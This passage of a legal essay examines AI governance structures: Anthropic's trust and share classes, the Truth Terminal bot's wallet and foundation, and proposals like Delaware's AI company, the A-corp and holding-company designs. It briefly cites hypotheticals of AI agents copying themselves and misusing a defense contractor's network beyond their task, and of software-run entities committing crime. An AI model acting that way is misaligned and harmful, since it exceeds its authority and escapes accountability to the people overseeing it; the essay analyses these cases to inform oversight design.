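Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who had worked on the design as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explained it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* in 2023. Morley is the Yale professor who helped draft the uniform act on directed trusts. According to the three lawyers, the founders believed that AI might soon become immensely powerful and that laws did not yet restrain the companies building it. The founders also thought Anthropic could lead on safety only if it succeeded commercially, so they wanted a legal structure that served both aims.

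Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a Delaware company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Stockholders ordinarily choose the directors of a public benefit corporation, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust takes most of that choice away from Anthropic's stockholders.

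Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a Delaware purpose trust under section 3556, and its purpose mirrors Anthropic's own. It has seats for five voting trustees. A separate trust institution in Delaware handles a few administrative matters, mainly to keep the trust under Delaware law.

In 2023 the trustees could elect one of Anthropic's five directors. That number was due to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money. By October 2026 they could fill four of seven seats. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed that month before selling shares to the public, confirms that the trustees can elect and remove a majority of the board.

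Anthropic chose the first trustees. Since then, the serving trustees have chosen new ones after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Each trustee serves a one-year term, so the others have to reconsider each colleague every year.

Trustees may not profit from Anthropic's success. The company's filing describes them as "financially disinterested". When Anthropic (2026) announced that the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke was joining them, it said that trustees hold no equity in the company and are independent of its management and investors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names three others: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation and chairs the trust, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs; the fifth seat was empty.

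The trustees have no authority over Anthropic's daily management or strategy, according to the filing described in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They can ask for information, although Anthropic may withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' confidential data. They also get advance notice of certain major actions. One example, according to a writer known as loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, is the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model to someone else. To stop such a transfer, the trustees would have to rely on the directors they had chosen.

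### The founders' vote

Since 2026 Anthropic's seven co-founders have had a special share of their own. The company has five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and others | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
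| F | A company owned by the co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of most directors | No |

The founders' share carries the right to fill the board seats that the trust does not control. Issuing more stock cannot dilute it. If the founders cannot reach a majority on how to vote, the share's votes are generally split in the same way as the Class A votes. The share disappears once the founders' holding company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

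Popular AI points out that it would be wrong to add the trust's power to the founders' 50.1%, because they apply to different votes. Neither the public nor the founders could use an ordinary election to vote out a director whom the trust had elected. The trustees, in turn, would have no general vote on whether the company should issue more stock.

The trust's majority also depends on the trustees filling their board seats. One of their directors resigned in May 2026, and according to loops, the seat was still empty in early October. This left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by other stockholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, normally able to break a tie. So for several months the trust lacked the majority it was entitled to, and management could win a vote that split along those lines.

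### Who can change the trust and who can sue

In 2023 there were three ways to make an important change to the trust:

1. The trustees and the stockholders could agree to it.
2. The trustees and the directors could agree to it, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
3. A large enough majority of stockholders could make the change without the trustees.

The second route should have closed once the trust could elect four of the seven directors. Morley and colleagues call the third route a "failsafe" against the trustees' actions. The majority it requires was designed to grow over time, because the company would need a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful.

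The founders' special share changed the balance of power again. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing by a writer on AI, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Public investors cannot outvote the founders on general matters, so the people who created the trust probably pose a greater threat to its power than public investors do.

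The enforcement rules are less reassuring. According to Morley and colleagues, the trust agreement can be enforced by Anthropic and by groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Delaware's statute permits this. But the trust exists partly to restrain the company and to balance its stockholders' wish for profit. Investors would have a strong reason to sue if the trustees chose directors so cautious that they cost the company billions, but hardly anyone with the right to sue would want to if the directors ignored safety and made investors rich.

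Anthropic itself could sue, but directors elected by the trustees would normally have a say in whether it did. The trust's purpose is to benefit humanity, but under these terms no one has standing to sue on humanity's behalf. If the trust were a charity, the Attorney General could enforce it, and the settlor of a Cayman trust could at least appoint an outsider as enforcer.

A breach would also be difficult to prove. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes experts who think Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. The trust has much the same purpose, so its trustees have similar leeway and could defend almost any competent director as good for humanity in the long term.

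### Too weak, too strong or too secret

Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely. Once enough of them leave, the trust will have the most power, but Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a good governance body, not an AI safety body. The list of trustees supports this view. A former central banker and the head of a health organisation may be very good at choosing directors but may not be able to tell whether a new model is safe.

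The company's defenders can reply that the trustees only have to find directors who can judge models and who will say no to the chief executive when necessary. Experience of running large institutions is useful for that. But the argument holds only if the directors have the technical knowledge or can get it from somebody independent. In October 2026, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were the head of a drug company and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

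*Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, raises a different objection to the trustees. It argues that through Fontaine, who runs a leading national security think tank, the security establishment gained a say in the company without having to buy it. Anthropic is unlikely to see this as a flaw, since it lists national security among the kinds of expertise it wants in trustees. But the objection does identify a weakness in letting trustees choose their successors, because a group that starts with one view of what benefits humanity can keep choosing people who share it.

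Investors have worried that the trust is too powerful and too secretive. Four days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, said the trust's rules were undisclosed and that it could fill the board and block important decisions. Earlier that month, loops had asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement, which might limit whom the trustees can elect. Whether or not the trust is too powerful, the complaint about secrecy is fair, because outsiders cannot judge whether trustees are following their instructions without seeing them.

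The founders' vote can also be defended, because their 50.1% stops investors from using general votes to push the company towards quick profits. The filing calls the co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". But their vote protects the mission only as long as they want to pursue it. In 2023, Morley and colleagues called the design an experiment. Nobody will know how well it works until the trustees and the founders seriously disagree about a decision with a lot of money at stake.

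Anthropic's arrangements also allow the trust's share to pass to somebody else or disappear. According to KSL, the filing says this preserves flexibility if circumstances change. Even if the new holder had no commitment to the mission, the directors would have to follow the company's public benefit rules. But they would depend on that holder for their seats, and the rules give them a lot of discretion.

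### Influence over the people who choose the board

Anthropic's trustees are human, and the trust is not a case of AI control. It is relevant to ownerless entities because it shows that a trust without beneficiaries can appoint most of a very large company's board. The Formosa trusts also controlled businesses, but they did so by owning billions of dollars of shares, while Anthropic's trust uses a single share with no economic value. Whoever guides its few trustees could therefore influence the whole company.

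Suppose a smaller AI company copies the arrangement, with Ben, Clara and Emil as its trustees. They need a new director, and 200 people are interested. The trustees ask a program to pick the best five. They then interview all five themselves and choose the one they like most.

This is advisory use, and it is lawful. But the program has rejected 195 people, and the trustees don't know who they were. If it tends to reject candidates who have criticised the AI industry, all five interviews may still go well. After a few years, the trustees could have filled every seat from lists like this without ever appointing someone they thought unsuitable.

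The problem would be worse if the company had made the program, because the trustees would then be using the company's own product to choose the directors who supervise the company. If the trustees had the same enforcers as Anthropic's trustees, only the company and its larger stockholders could take them to court, and neither would have much reason to object to directors friendly to the company.

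If the trust document required the trustees to appoint whoever the program ranked first, the ranking would bind them unless that candidate were plainly unfit or had a serious conflict of interest. Whoever could change the program would then have most of the power to choose the board.

Ben, Clara and Emil could keep more of that power with little effort. They could use a program from a supplier with no connection to the company, and write down what they had asked it to look for. Before each appointment, they could also read 20 of the rejected applications, picked at random, and interview anyone who seemed better than the five on the list.

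## Truth Terminal: an AI's money, a human council and a planned foundation

Andy Ayrey, whom the journalist Helm describes as an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, wanted a legal body to look after the chatbot Truth Terminal and its money. By January 2025 the chatbot's crypto wallet held tokens worth $43 million on paper.

### How a chatbot got a wallet

In early 2024 Ayrey had two copies of Anthropic's model Claude talk to each other in an endless loop. Over about 9,000 conversations they produced, among other things, a mock religion about a notorious shock image from the early internet. He then trained another model on his own chats with Claude, hoping to make a copy of himself. Pirate Wires, an American technology publication, reported in a March 2025 profile of him that a coding mistake filled the training data with exchanges in which he had provoked Claude into refusing. The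 new model's writing was crude, funny and preoccupied with the mock religion.

Ayrey gave the bot an account on the social network X in July 2024. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen was among its first few dozen followers, and within a week the two were negotiating. The bot asked for money for a new processor, "AI tunings" and "financial security". Andreessen offered $50,000 in bitcoin, and the bot accepted on condition that it could keep to its core goals of fart jokes, poetry and the religion. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reports that Ayrey confirmed the payment, and that an employee of the crypto exchange Coinbase offered to help set up a secure wallet. Arkham (2024), a firm that tracks crypto wallets, says the bot created a wallet and replied with its address.

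That October a crypto trader created a cryptocurrency based on the religion, a memecoin (a coin based on a joke) called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, and the bot endorsed it. About a week later all the GOAT in existence was worth almost $300 million, and Blockworks, a crypto news site, valued the bot's wallet at more than $500,000. Other people sent the bot tokens they had invented, hoping it would mention them, which Blockworks called cheap advertising.

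The $43 million figure comes from *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal* (Vasileva, 2025), which counted more than 500 different tokens in the wallet. A single donated token, BORI, apparently made up more than $25 million of this. Nobody could have spent most of the money, because selling a large amount of an obscure token makes its price collapse.

### The promise and the foundation

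In October 2024, while GOAT was rising, Ayrey said he managed the bot's wallet himself and would transfer it to a trust or similar legal entity designed to meet the bot's needs, according to the summary of his statement in ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*. He said he would not change the wallet's holdings until there was a transparent way to govern it. He also held 1.25 million GOAT of his own, which other people had given him. He said he had not traded since the excitement began, because he knew so much about how the bot worked that trading would be unfair.

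In January 2025 Ayrey announced a foundation. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) says it would manage the bot's wallets and intellectual property, protect it from outside interference, and arrange legal and technical help. It had enough money to hire staff, make grants and buy the chips that AI models run on. Ayrey had also gathered a council to serve as the bot's agents, advocates and training data. CoinGape's *GOAT Price Pumps 16% As Truth Terminal Dumps FARTCOIN For Goatseus Maximus* (2025) calls its members "highly ethical humans". He described the foundation and council as a short-term fix, like a guardianship, until the bot could become autonomous.

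Truth Terminal cannot own anything, so the foundation would have to own the tokens itself. Comparing the arrangement to a guardianship is therefore misleading, because a guardian manages property that already belongs to somebody else, such as a child who has inherited a house.

The foundation's legal status is much less clear. Reports of Ayrey's announcement do not give a country, a registration number or the name of any council member. The Grid's *Truth Terminal*, a project profile from July 2026, lists the bot as active but names no legal entity. As of late 2026 there is no known register entry for the foundation, so it could be a registered legal person, a private trust or an unfinished plan. The word "foundation" does not identify its legal form either. New Zealand has no special legal form for foundations, so one set up there would have to be something else, such as a trust or a company.

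### Who decides what to buy

The bot has posted about plans for its own data centre and for planting forests, but its posts cannot move money. When the project sold some of its tokens in January 2025, Ayrey and a finance committee made the decision. The reports do not say who sat on the committee, how it related to the council, whether either group could have stopped Ayrey, or whether anyone asked the bot. Pirate Wires says the foundation lets the bot enter into contracts "with the help of human custodians", so in practice a person has to agree and sign.

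On this evidence, the arrangement is advisory, since people are free to ignore the bot's requests. Nothing Ayrey has announced suggests that the bot could give binding instructions.

Two events in the Pirate Wires profile show why the bot's requests should not bind the council. Someone threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave, and it responded by posting about a token. If its requests had been binding, the same threat might have led to a payment. Ayrey later added a filter to reduce the bot's exposure to crypto promoters.

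The bot has also repeatedly offered Ayrey all of its memecoin money. A council that had to obey the bot would have given the whole fund to Ayrey, the founder, whose chats had trained the model. In a foundation meant to protect the bot, the council should refuse such an offer, however sincere it sounds.

Even as an adviser, the bot is not very independent of the council members it advises. Ayrey intended their conversations to become training data, and if they do, some of the bot's later advice will repeat their own opinions.

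### Selling the Fartcoin

Fartcoin, another memecoin the bot had inspired, was one of its largest holdings. In early January 2025, Ayrey and the finance committee discussed how to manage the wallet without disrupting the market. They accepted an anonymous buyer's offer and completed the sale on 21 January. According to Vasileva, the buyer took 15 million Fartcoin. The coins would have been worth almost $22 million at the market price two days later, $1.45 each, but the reports do not include the price the buyer paid.

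The main condition of the sale was that the tokens be "held responsibly", according to Jakobson in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future*. In ChainCatcher's summary, the buyer must not sell in a way that affects market prices. This would be difficult to enforce. Transfers between wallets are public, so observers might see the buyer selling, but anyone enforcing the condition would have to identify the buyer, show that the sale had moved the price, and have the right to sue.

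The project spent some of the proceeds on more GOAT, which it planned to hold long term. CoinGape reports that in the 24 hours around the announcement, GOAT rose 16% and Fartcoin fell by about as much.

Ayrey helped decide to buy GOAT for the project while owning GOAT himself. If he still had all 1.25 million, the day's rise added about $54,000 to their paper value. He had disclosed the holding in October, and in January he said he would donate his GOAT to the bot when it became practical, so there is no reason to assume he supported the purchase for the money. But a trustee in his position would normally have to show that somebody without a stake had approved it, and without published rules, outsiders cannot check whether anyone did.

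He had also promised not to change the holdings until a transparent process was in place, and at best he kept that promise in part. By the time of the sale he had a committee, but the public did not know its members or rules, and a "sustainable council structure" was still on his list of future work.

Selling was probably still a good decision. Rabbit (2026) reports in *What Is Fartcoin?* that Fartcoin has fallen 92% from its peak of $2.48, to about $0.20. The Fartcoin the project kept was worth about $7.4 million in January 2025 and would be worth about $1 million at $0.20.

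### Holding the keys and owning the tokens

A private key is a secret number that authorises payments from a crypto wallet. Anyone who knows it can move the tokens, but that does not make them the owner. *The Property Law of Crypto Tokens* (2023) makes this point by comparing the tokens to a car, which does not change owners whenever somebody else gets the keys.

One of the leading cases, *Ruscoe v Cryptopia*, comes from Ayrey's country, New Zealand, and concerned a crypto exchange that went into liquidation after a hack. The exchange controlled the keys, but in 2020 the High Court held that the tokens were property and that the exchange held them on trust for its customers. A court in the British Virgin Islands later reached different conclusions about different wallets in a case about Torque, another failed platform.

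Ayrey managed Truth Terminal's wallet, but that does not show who owned the tokens before the foundation existed. The bot did not own them, because it is not a legal person. That leaves two main possibilities.

The simpler view is that Ayrey owned them, because people had given them to him for his project. Helm reads Andreessen's grant in much this way, as an apparent attempt to fund Ayrey's work. This view also fits the tokens that promoters sent as advertising, since the promoters wanted publicity and expected nothing back.

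The other possibility is that Ayrey held some of the money on trust to support the bot, as a donor who had written "this is only for Truth Terminal" might argue. But keeping the bot running is unlikely to be a charitable purpose, and a private trust for that purpose would probably fail under the beneficiary principle, which New Zealand inherited from England. The money would then go back to the donor.

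Ayrey's lawyers seem to have taken the first possibility seriously. Vasileva reports that they wanted a way to assign the assets to Truth Terminal without leaving him with an outsized tax bill based on paper values. A person who owes tax on $43 million of tokens that he cannot sell might not have the money to pay it.

To move the fortune into a foundation, Ayrey therefore has to transfer both ownership of the tokens, for instance with a signed deed of gift, and control of the wallets. If he transferred only ownership, he could still spend the foundation's tokens. If he gave the council control of the wallets but kept ownership, it could spend tokens that still belonged to him, and his creditors might have a claim on them. CoinGape reports that he had found the lowest-risk way to assign custody to the legal body, but it doesn't say who now holds the keys.

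### What a foundation would add

If the foundation is a legal person, it can rent servers, employ a programmer and own the rights to the bot's name. If it did not pay for the servers, the supplier would normally sue the foundation and could not claim Ayrey's personal assets, such as his house.

The foundation would also give tax offices and injured people somebody to pursue. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) describes the risk that creators will hide their connection to an AI, perhaps by letting it support itself from an anonymous crypto address, and proposes that the law assign a traceable owner who can be held liable and taxed. Truth Terminal has never had that problem, because Ayrey is publicly known as its creator. But a foundation would be a poor substitute for him if nobody could find out where it was registered or who sat on its council.

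Succession is a stronger reason to have a foundation. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a piece of speculative fiction and design, imagines a son whose dead father's AI agent keeps trading from its wallet, with nothing on the blockchain to show that the father has died.

Suppose Ana runs a similar bot from her own wallet and dies. The tokens belong to her estate, but her heirs cannot move them unless they find the key, while a former assistant who knows the key could empty the wallet. If a foundation owned the tokens, her death would not change the owner, and the council could put somebody else in charge of payments. But the foundation would still need a second way into the wallet, because if Ana kept the only key in her head, nobody could spend the tokens after she died.

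The foundation's home country would determine how far anyone could enforce its purpose. In Switzerland a public authority would check that the money served the purpose, whereas in the Cayman Islands or Panama enforcement might depend on whom Ayrey had named in the founding documents. A fan who sent $100 of bitcoin to support the bot's poetry would probably have no right to sue if the council spent it on a car.

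The bot could not sue either, but it could complain to its followers on X, who numbered about 250,000 in March 2025, and that might embarrass a careless council. However, Ayrey has said he does not let the bot post some things, so he could presumably stop a complaint about himself.

A foundation would not make the bot independent. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a wallet lets an AI agent pay for things without a human approving each payment, but its operators can still shut down the model or the computers it runs on. They could still do so if a foundation owned the wallet. The foundation would be the legal person, and the people on its council would decide what it did.

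If the foundation's purpose is to preserve Truth Terminal, the council would also have to decide how much retraining it could allow before the result was a different bot. Ayrey's research lab, Upward Spiral, wants to train Truth Terminal in "pro-social" values, and the bot is already sweeter than it was in 2024.

### An art project with a bank balance

Sceptics see Truth Terminal as an art project that Ayrey runs. The Daily Dot disputed headlines announcing that an autonomous AI was about to become a millionaire on its own, pointing out that the money came from memecoin traders and Andreessen. Blockworks called the spectacle "AI theater".

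Ayrey's description of his work supports much of this. In Agnew's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, where he is described as the bot's "human operator", he explains that he selects among branches of its output and steers towards the novel ones. He had said in October 2024 that the bot wrote all its tweets itself. Both statements can be true, but someone who picks one reply out of ten greatly influences what the bot seems to want.

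He does not claim that the bot is a person. He told Agnew that language models simulate people very well and that there is a deep risk in believing they have souls. He said Truth Terminal talks like a teenage boy but reasons like a toddler. But he thinks it has a kind of agency, because its humour persuaded him to act on its behalf and its ideas led strangers to create and promote tokens. Pirate Wires describes him as "committed to the bit" of treating it as a sovereign entity.

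The sceptics are right that humans control the money. Ayrey managed the wallet, and he and his committee arranged the sale. But Ayrey is right that the bot's posts had large effects he did not plan. Strangers created GOAT, and its price rose sharply after the bot endorsed it. A human comedian with a large following might have had the same effect, but could have kept the tokens.

Ayrey hopes the bot will one day choose to become an investor and sit on his board. The other directors could listen to its advice, but under current law someone else would have to take the seat.

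## Designs that keep an owner: Delaware's proposed AI company and its rivals

Anyone Truth Terminal harmed could at least have tried to sue Ayrey. In *Algorithmic Entities*, the law professor Lynn LoPucki worries about legal entities with no person behind them to sue. Three recent proposals would let software run a company that still has a responsible owner.

### LoPucki's case against entities without human controllers

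LoPucki accepts Bayern's argument that software can control an LLC and thinks it applies to most kinds of legal entity in most countries. Such entities would have their greatest advantage in crime. Police can arrest a human gang leader, and fear of prison deters some people from becoming one, but a program has no body to arrest, does not fear death and can copy itself. In LoPucki's most extreme example, an entity matches customers with hired killers and launders its fees through layers of shell companies.

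A program could attempt some of this without a company, but a company would give it an identity. People could trade with it without realising that no human was in charge.

LoPucki also doubts that governments could prevent this. Most American states register companies without finding out who controls them, and a company can move to another state if its own tightens the rules. States compete for registration fees, so each has a reason to ask few questions.

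In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, Brensing (2026) replies that newer rules on reporting beneficial owners partly address these concerns. That reply is stronger for Europe than for the United States, where the Treasury exempted domestic companies from its reporting rule in March 2025.

LoPucki's argument is about entities that lack controllers, and an entity with no owner can still have controllers. A Swiss foundation has no owner, but a court can order its council members to pay compensation. In the Cayman Islands, a trustee who steals from a STAR trust can go to prison. The argument applies much more strongly to the Panamanian foundation whose only council member is a memberless LLC. It also applies to some extent when human office-holders sign whatever a program recommends, because the threat of punishment does little to deter them if they don't know what they are signing.

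A company may also help a criminal program less than LoPucki suggests. It has a registered address and usually a bank account, which a court can freeze more easily than an anonymous crypto wallet.

### Delaware's proposed AI company

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, who support a proposed type of Delaware company called the artificial intelligence company (AIC), make a similar point. In *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (July 2026), they argued that banning AI-run companies would fail, and that a recognised legal form would give injured people a defined target for their claims.

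A draft bill dated 2 June 2026, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would make an AI agent the company's manager and defines "person" to include an AI agent where it refers to the manager. Software would therefore hold an office, which none of the foundations, trusts or Cayman companies allows. The agent would have to follow the company's operating agreement and document every action in a signed record.

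The AIC must have exactly one member, who supplies its capital and owns the right to its profits. If the company has no agent, the member must run the business and appoint a new agent within 30 days. If it has no member, it dissolves. That rules out Bayern's plan, in which the founder withdraws and leaves the software in charge.

Fraud usually requires intent, so the draft presumes that an agent intended its actions and any consequences a sensible person would have foreseen. It also presumes that the agent and the company know whatever the agent can work out from its training.

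### What the owner has to pay

Suppose Ana sets up Compass AIC to scan maps for libraries. During the test period, only a Delaware entity can apply to be a member, so she applies through Ana Maps LLC. The Secretary of State sets the minimum capital, say at $100,000. Compass has $250,000 in cash and owes $120,000, which leaves $130,000, so it meets the minimum.

The agent then deletes a university's scans, which cost $400,000 to replace. Compass now owes $520,000 and still has only $250,000.

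The draft protects Ana Maps from a claim that Compass was merely its tool, as long as Compass had adequate capital when the agent deleted the scans. Ana Maps loses this protection if it used Compass for fraud or a willful violation of law, or if it allowed business that it knew, or should have known, fell outside Compass's stated purpose.

However, the member must also add money whenever the company needs it to stay adequately capitalized, and a creditor can enforce this duty. Read literally, the duty would require Ana Maps to put in more than $370,000, enough to cover every debt and restore the $100,000 minimum, which would cancel most of the protection. A court might limit the duty to the ordinary needs of the business, but the draft does not settle the question. According to Jenkins (2026), law professor Ann Lipton has also questioned whether the liability shield would work as intended.

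Even on the literal reading, the university could collect only what Ana Maps had. An applicant must prove that it has adequate capital of its own, so officials could reject an empty shell. But the draft does not require the member to keep adequate capital afterward, so Ana Maps might later pay most of its money to Ana.

John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the bill's principal drafter, told the news site Spotlight Delaware that the protection is similar to what any limited liability company offers. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called the protection too generous, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Jenkins asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films.

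Zeberkiewicz's comparison leaves out the managers. An ordinary company's owners have limited liability, but its human managers can be sued personally or imprisoned for fraud. An AIC's manager has no money and cannot go to prison. Delaware would therefore give owners the usual protection while removing the people who normally remain responsible. This is a good reason to enforce the capital duty strictly.

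### A supervised test

At first, AICs could operate only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which companies can get exemptions from some rules. A committee with ten voting members would decide who may take part:

- the Secretary of State, who chairs it, and two people she appoints
- the Chief Justice, who heads the state's Supreme Court
- the Attorney General
- the head of Delaware's AI Commission
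- two lawyers and two people with AI experience, appointed by the governor

The Chief Justice's seat is awkward because the Court of Chancery would hear disputes about an AIC's business, and its decisions can be appealed to the Supreme Court. The Chief Justice can send somebody else to the meetings, but the Supreme Court would still be connected to the decision to admit the company.

Before dealing with a customer, Compass would have to disclose who its member is, when the test ends, how to complain and that Delaware does not endorse it. The definition of a customer covers only entities, so Compass could apparently sell scans to a university but not to a private collector. Compass also could not go into banking.

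The Secretary of State could suspend the test immediately and order Compass to dissolve, for instance if she had reasonable grounds to believe that its member was about to break the law. Ana Maps could appeal to the committee, but the draft allows no further appeal. A creditor, the Attorney General or the Secretary of State could also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve Compass for being undercapitalized. Ana Maps would have to swear in its application that it can shut down the agent.

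Each test could last up to 24 months. The sandbox would close 30 months after it started, and the act would expire 36 months after becoming law unless legislators extended it.

These controls are stricter than any that apply to a Panamanian foundation, but many of them are part of the trial only. Patibanda-Sanchez told Delaware's AI Commission that she wants to move the AIC into permanent law if the tests go well. The separate chapter on AICs would keep the member, the capital duty and the signed records, but it would not include the admission committee or the warnings to customers unless legislators added them.

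### Who is proposing it, and how far it has got

John Nay is the founder and chief executive of Norm Ai, which builds AI for legal and compliance work. His company leads the public-private partnership developing the framework for companies to use AICs (Norm Ai, 2026). Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, so she would set the minimum capital and run the sandbox she is promoting.

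The state would also earn money, because each AIC would pay $1,000 a year in tax. Patibanda-Sanchez has said that a new type of entity could be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Company taxes and fees already bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of Delaware's revenue. Although this doesn't show that the proposal is bad, it fits LoPucki's account of states competing for registrations. So does Patibanda-Sanchez and Nay's warning that the business will go offshore if America does not welcome it.

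The bill was still a draft on 19 November, when *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reported that nobody had introduced it in the General Assembly. A legislator on the subcommittee behind the bill told Spotlight Delaware that the assembly would not consider it until 2027. To pass, the bill needs the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax.

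Delaware's proposal has also drawn a congressional inquiry. In October 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about safety assessments and industry involvement. Comer warned that the inquiry could lead to federal limits on state AI projects. But the Democrat Robert Garcia is about to take over the committee (Sprunt, 2026, *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records*), so he will decide whether to continue the inquiry.

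Secrecy may become a bigger issue if the bill advances. Quinn points out that, under the bill, Delaware's freedom of information law would not cover many of the records that companies give the regulators. The committee would have to publish a final report, but until then outsiders might learn little about a test that went wrong.

### The A-corp and the problem of counting AIs

Delaware's draft assumes that people can tell which agent runs which company. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib think this will often be difficult. They imagine a man who lets an AI agent speed up his home internet. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other AI systems. Three months later the FBI arrives because his network has been using a defense contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which one was responsible.

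Arbel and colleagues divide the problem of identifying AIs in two. "Thin" identity means connecting each action of an AI to a human being. "Thick" identity means sorting the AIs themselves into lasting units with consistent goals, so that the law can reward or punish the right one. They propose to solve both with an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which AIs run but identifiable humans must own.

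Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate. If Ana owned an A-corp, she would give its certificate to an AI manager, which could pass on limited permissions to other agents. One agent might be allowed to spend $500 a month on storage and nothing else. Only contracts made with the certificate would bind the A-corp, and these could be traced to Ana, who would be responsible for harm she could reasonably have prevented.

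The argument for thick identity is that A-corps would own the money and other resources AIs need to pursue their goals. If the manager wants to preserve maps but shares full control with an agent that wants to trade cryptocurrency, that agent might spend the archive's money on tokens. The manager therefore has a reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. Arbel and colleagues expect this to make A-corps stable units. They also expect A-corps to respond to fines, because a fine leaves less money for their goals.

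This prediction is a response to LoPucki, who thinks AI-run entities would be impossible to punish. It is plausible for a program that needs money for years, but much weaker for one whose goal is a single theft, since the threat of losing its company's assets afterwards would not deter it. The prediction also assumes that agents have fairly stable goals and can recognise them in each other, which may not hold for agents that change with every update.

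Another difficulty is that an agent has no reason to show a certificate when it needs no one's agreement, as with the agent that used the defense contractor's network. The certificate works well for contracts and payments, because the other party can insist on seeing it. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption will not be enough, and discuss a registry and legal mandates. To prevent cases like the defense contractor's, a mandate would probably have to cover the companies that supply agents with computing power and internet access.

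### Brensing's holding company

Brensing, an independent researcher with the AGI Rights Project, proposes that an AI act through an operating company with a limited purpose, under a holding company that humans control. The holding company would bear ultimate liability and could reverse the arrangement. Brensing wants the structure to work whether or not AIs are conscious, and hopes that a record of responsible behaviour could justify giving them more freedom later.

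For the map archive, Ana Holdings would own Map Operations, and the AI would run it. If the AI started selling copies of maps without permission, Ana Holdings could replace the AI or close Map Operations.

Brensing is developing a trial with limited companies in the European Union. Existing law may restrict what the AI can do in the trial. A German GmbH, for example, would still need a human director.

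To fulfil the promise of ultimate liability, Ana Holdings would also have to guarantee its subsidiary's debts, because a parent company does not normally owe them. Even then, a library with a €300,000 claim would recover little if Ana Holdings had only €20,000. Brensing describes this as human liability, but Ana would not be personally liable just because she controlled the holding company.

### What an owner adds

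All three designs bring back some of what an owner does in an ordinary company.

| | Delaware AIC | A-corp | Brensing's structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital at risk | The member's contribution, plus a duty to add more | The A-corp's own property | The operating company's assets, then the holding company's |
| Someone to sue | The AIC, and the member in some cases | The A-corp, and an owner who could have prevented the harm | The operating company, then the holding company |
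| Someone to switch it off | The member, the Secretary of State or a court | The owner, presumably by withdrawing the certificate | The holding company |

Of the three designs, Delaware's draft has the most detailed rules on capital and is the only one that gives named officials the power to stop the agent. The A-corp has the clearest link to a human. Brensing's structure needs the least new law if a human director remains in the operating company, but it is then also the least different from an ordinary corporate group.

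Ownership helps most when the owner would lose money. Ana will want to stop Compass's agent if it pays three times the market price for storage. But if it earns $50,000 a month by copying maps that other people own, she has a reason not to look closely. An owner protects outsiders from the agent only if the owner has to pay for the harm it does to them. The council of a Swiss foundation would not keep the money from the copying, so it might be more willing to stop the agent, but it would also have less reason to notice the storage bill.

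### When the owner has no owner

Ana could defeat much of the purpose of these designs by making an ownerless entity the company's owner. The maps would then belong to a company with a member, as the law required, but nobody would own that member.

Delaware's draft blocks only the simplest ownerless structures. A Panamanian foundation or a Cayman foundation company could not be the member, because a member that is an entity must be a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC. One AIC also cannot be the member of another. But the draft sets no rules on who owns the member. Ana Maps LLC would still qualify if a Cayman foundation company owned it, or if a trustee held it for charity, as with an orphan SPV. A Delaware nonprofit corporation, which has no owners, might qualify directly.

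Ana could try to make Compass own itself. Compass would own Ana Maps, and Ana Maps would be the only member of Compass. The ban on one AIC owning another would not cover this, because Ana Maps is an ordinary LLC. The arrangement resembles Bayern's pair of LLCs that own each other.

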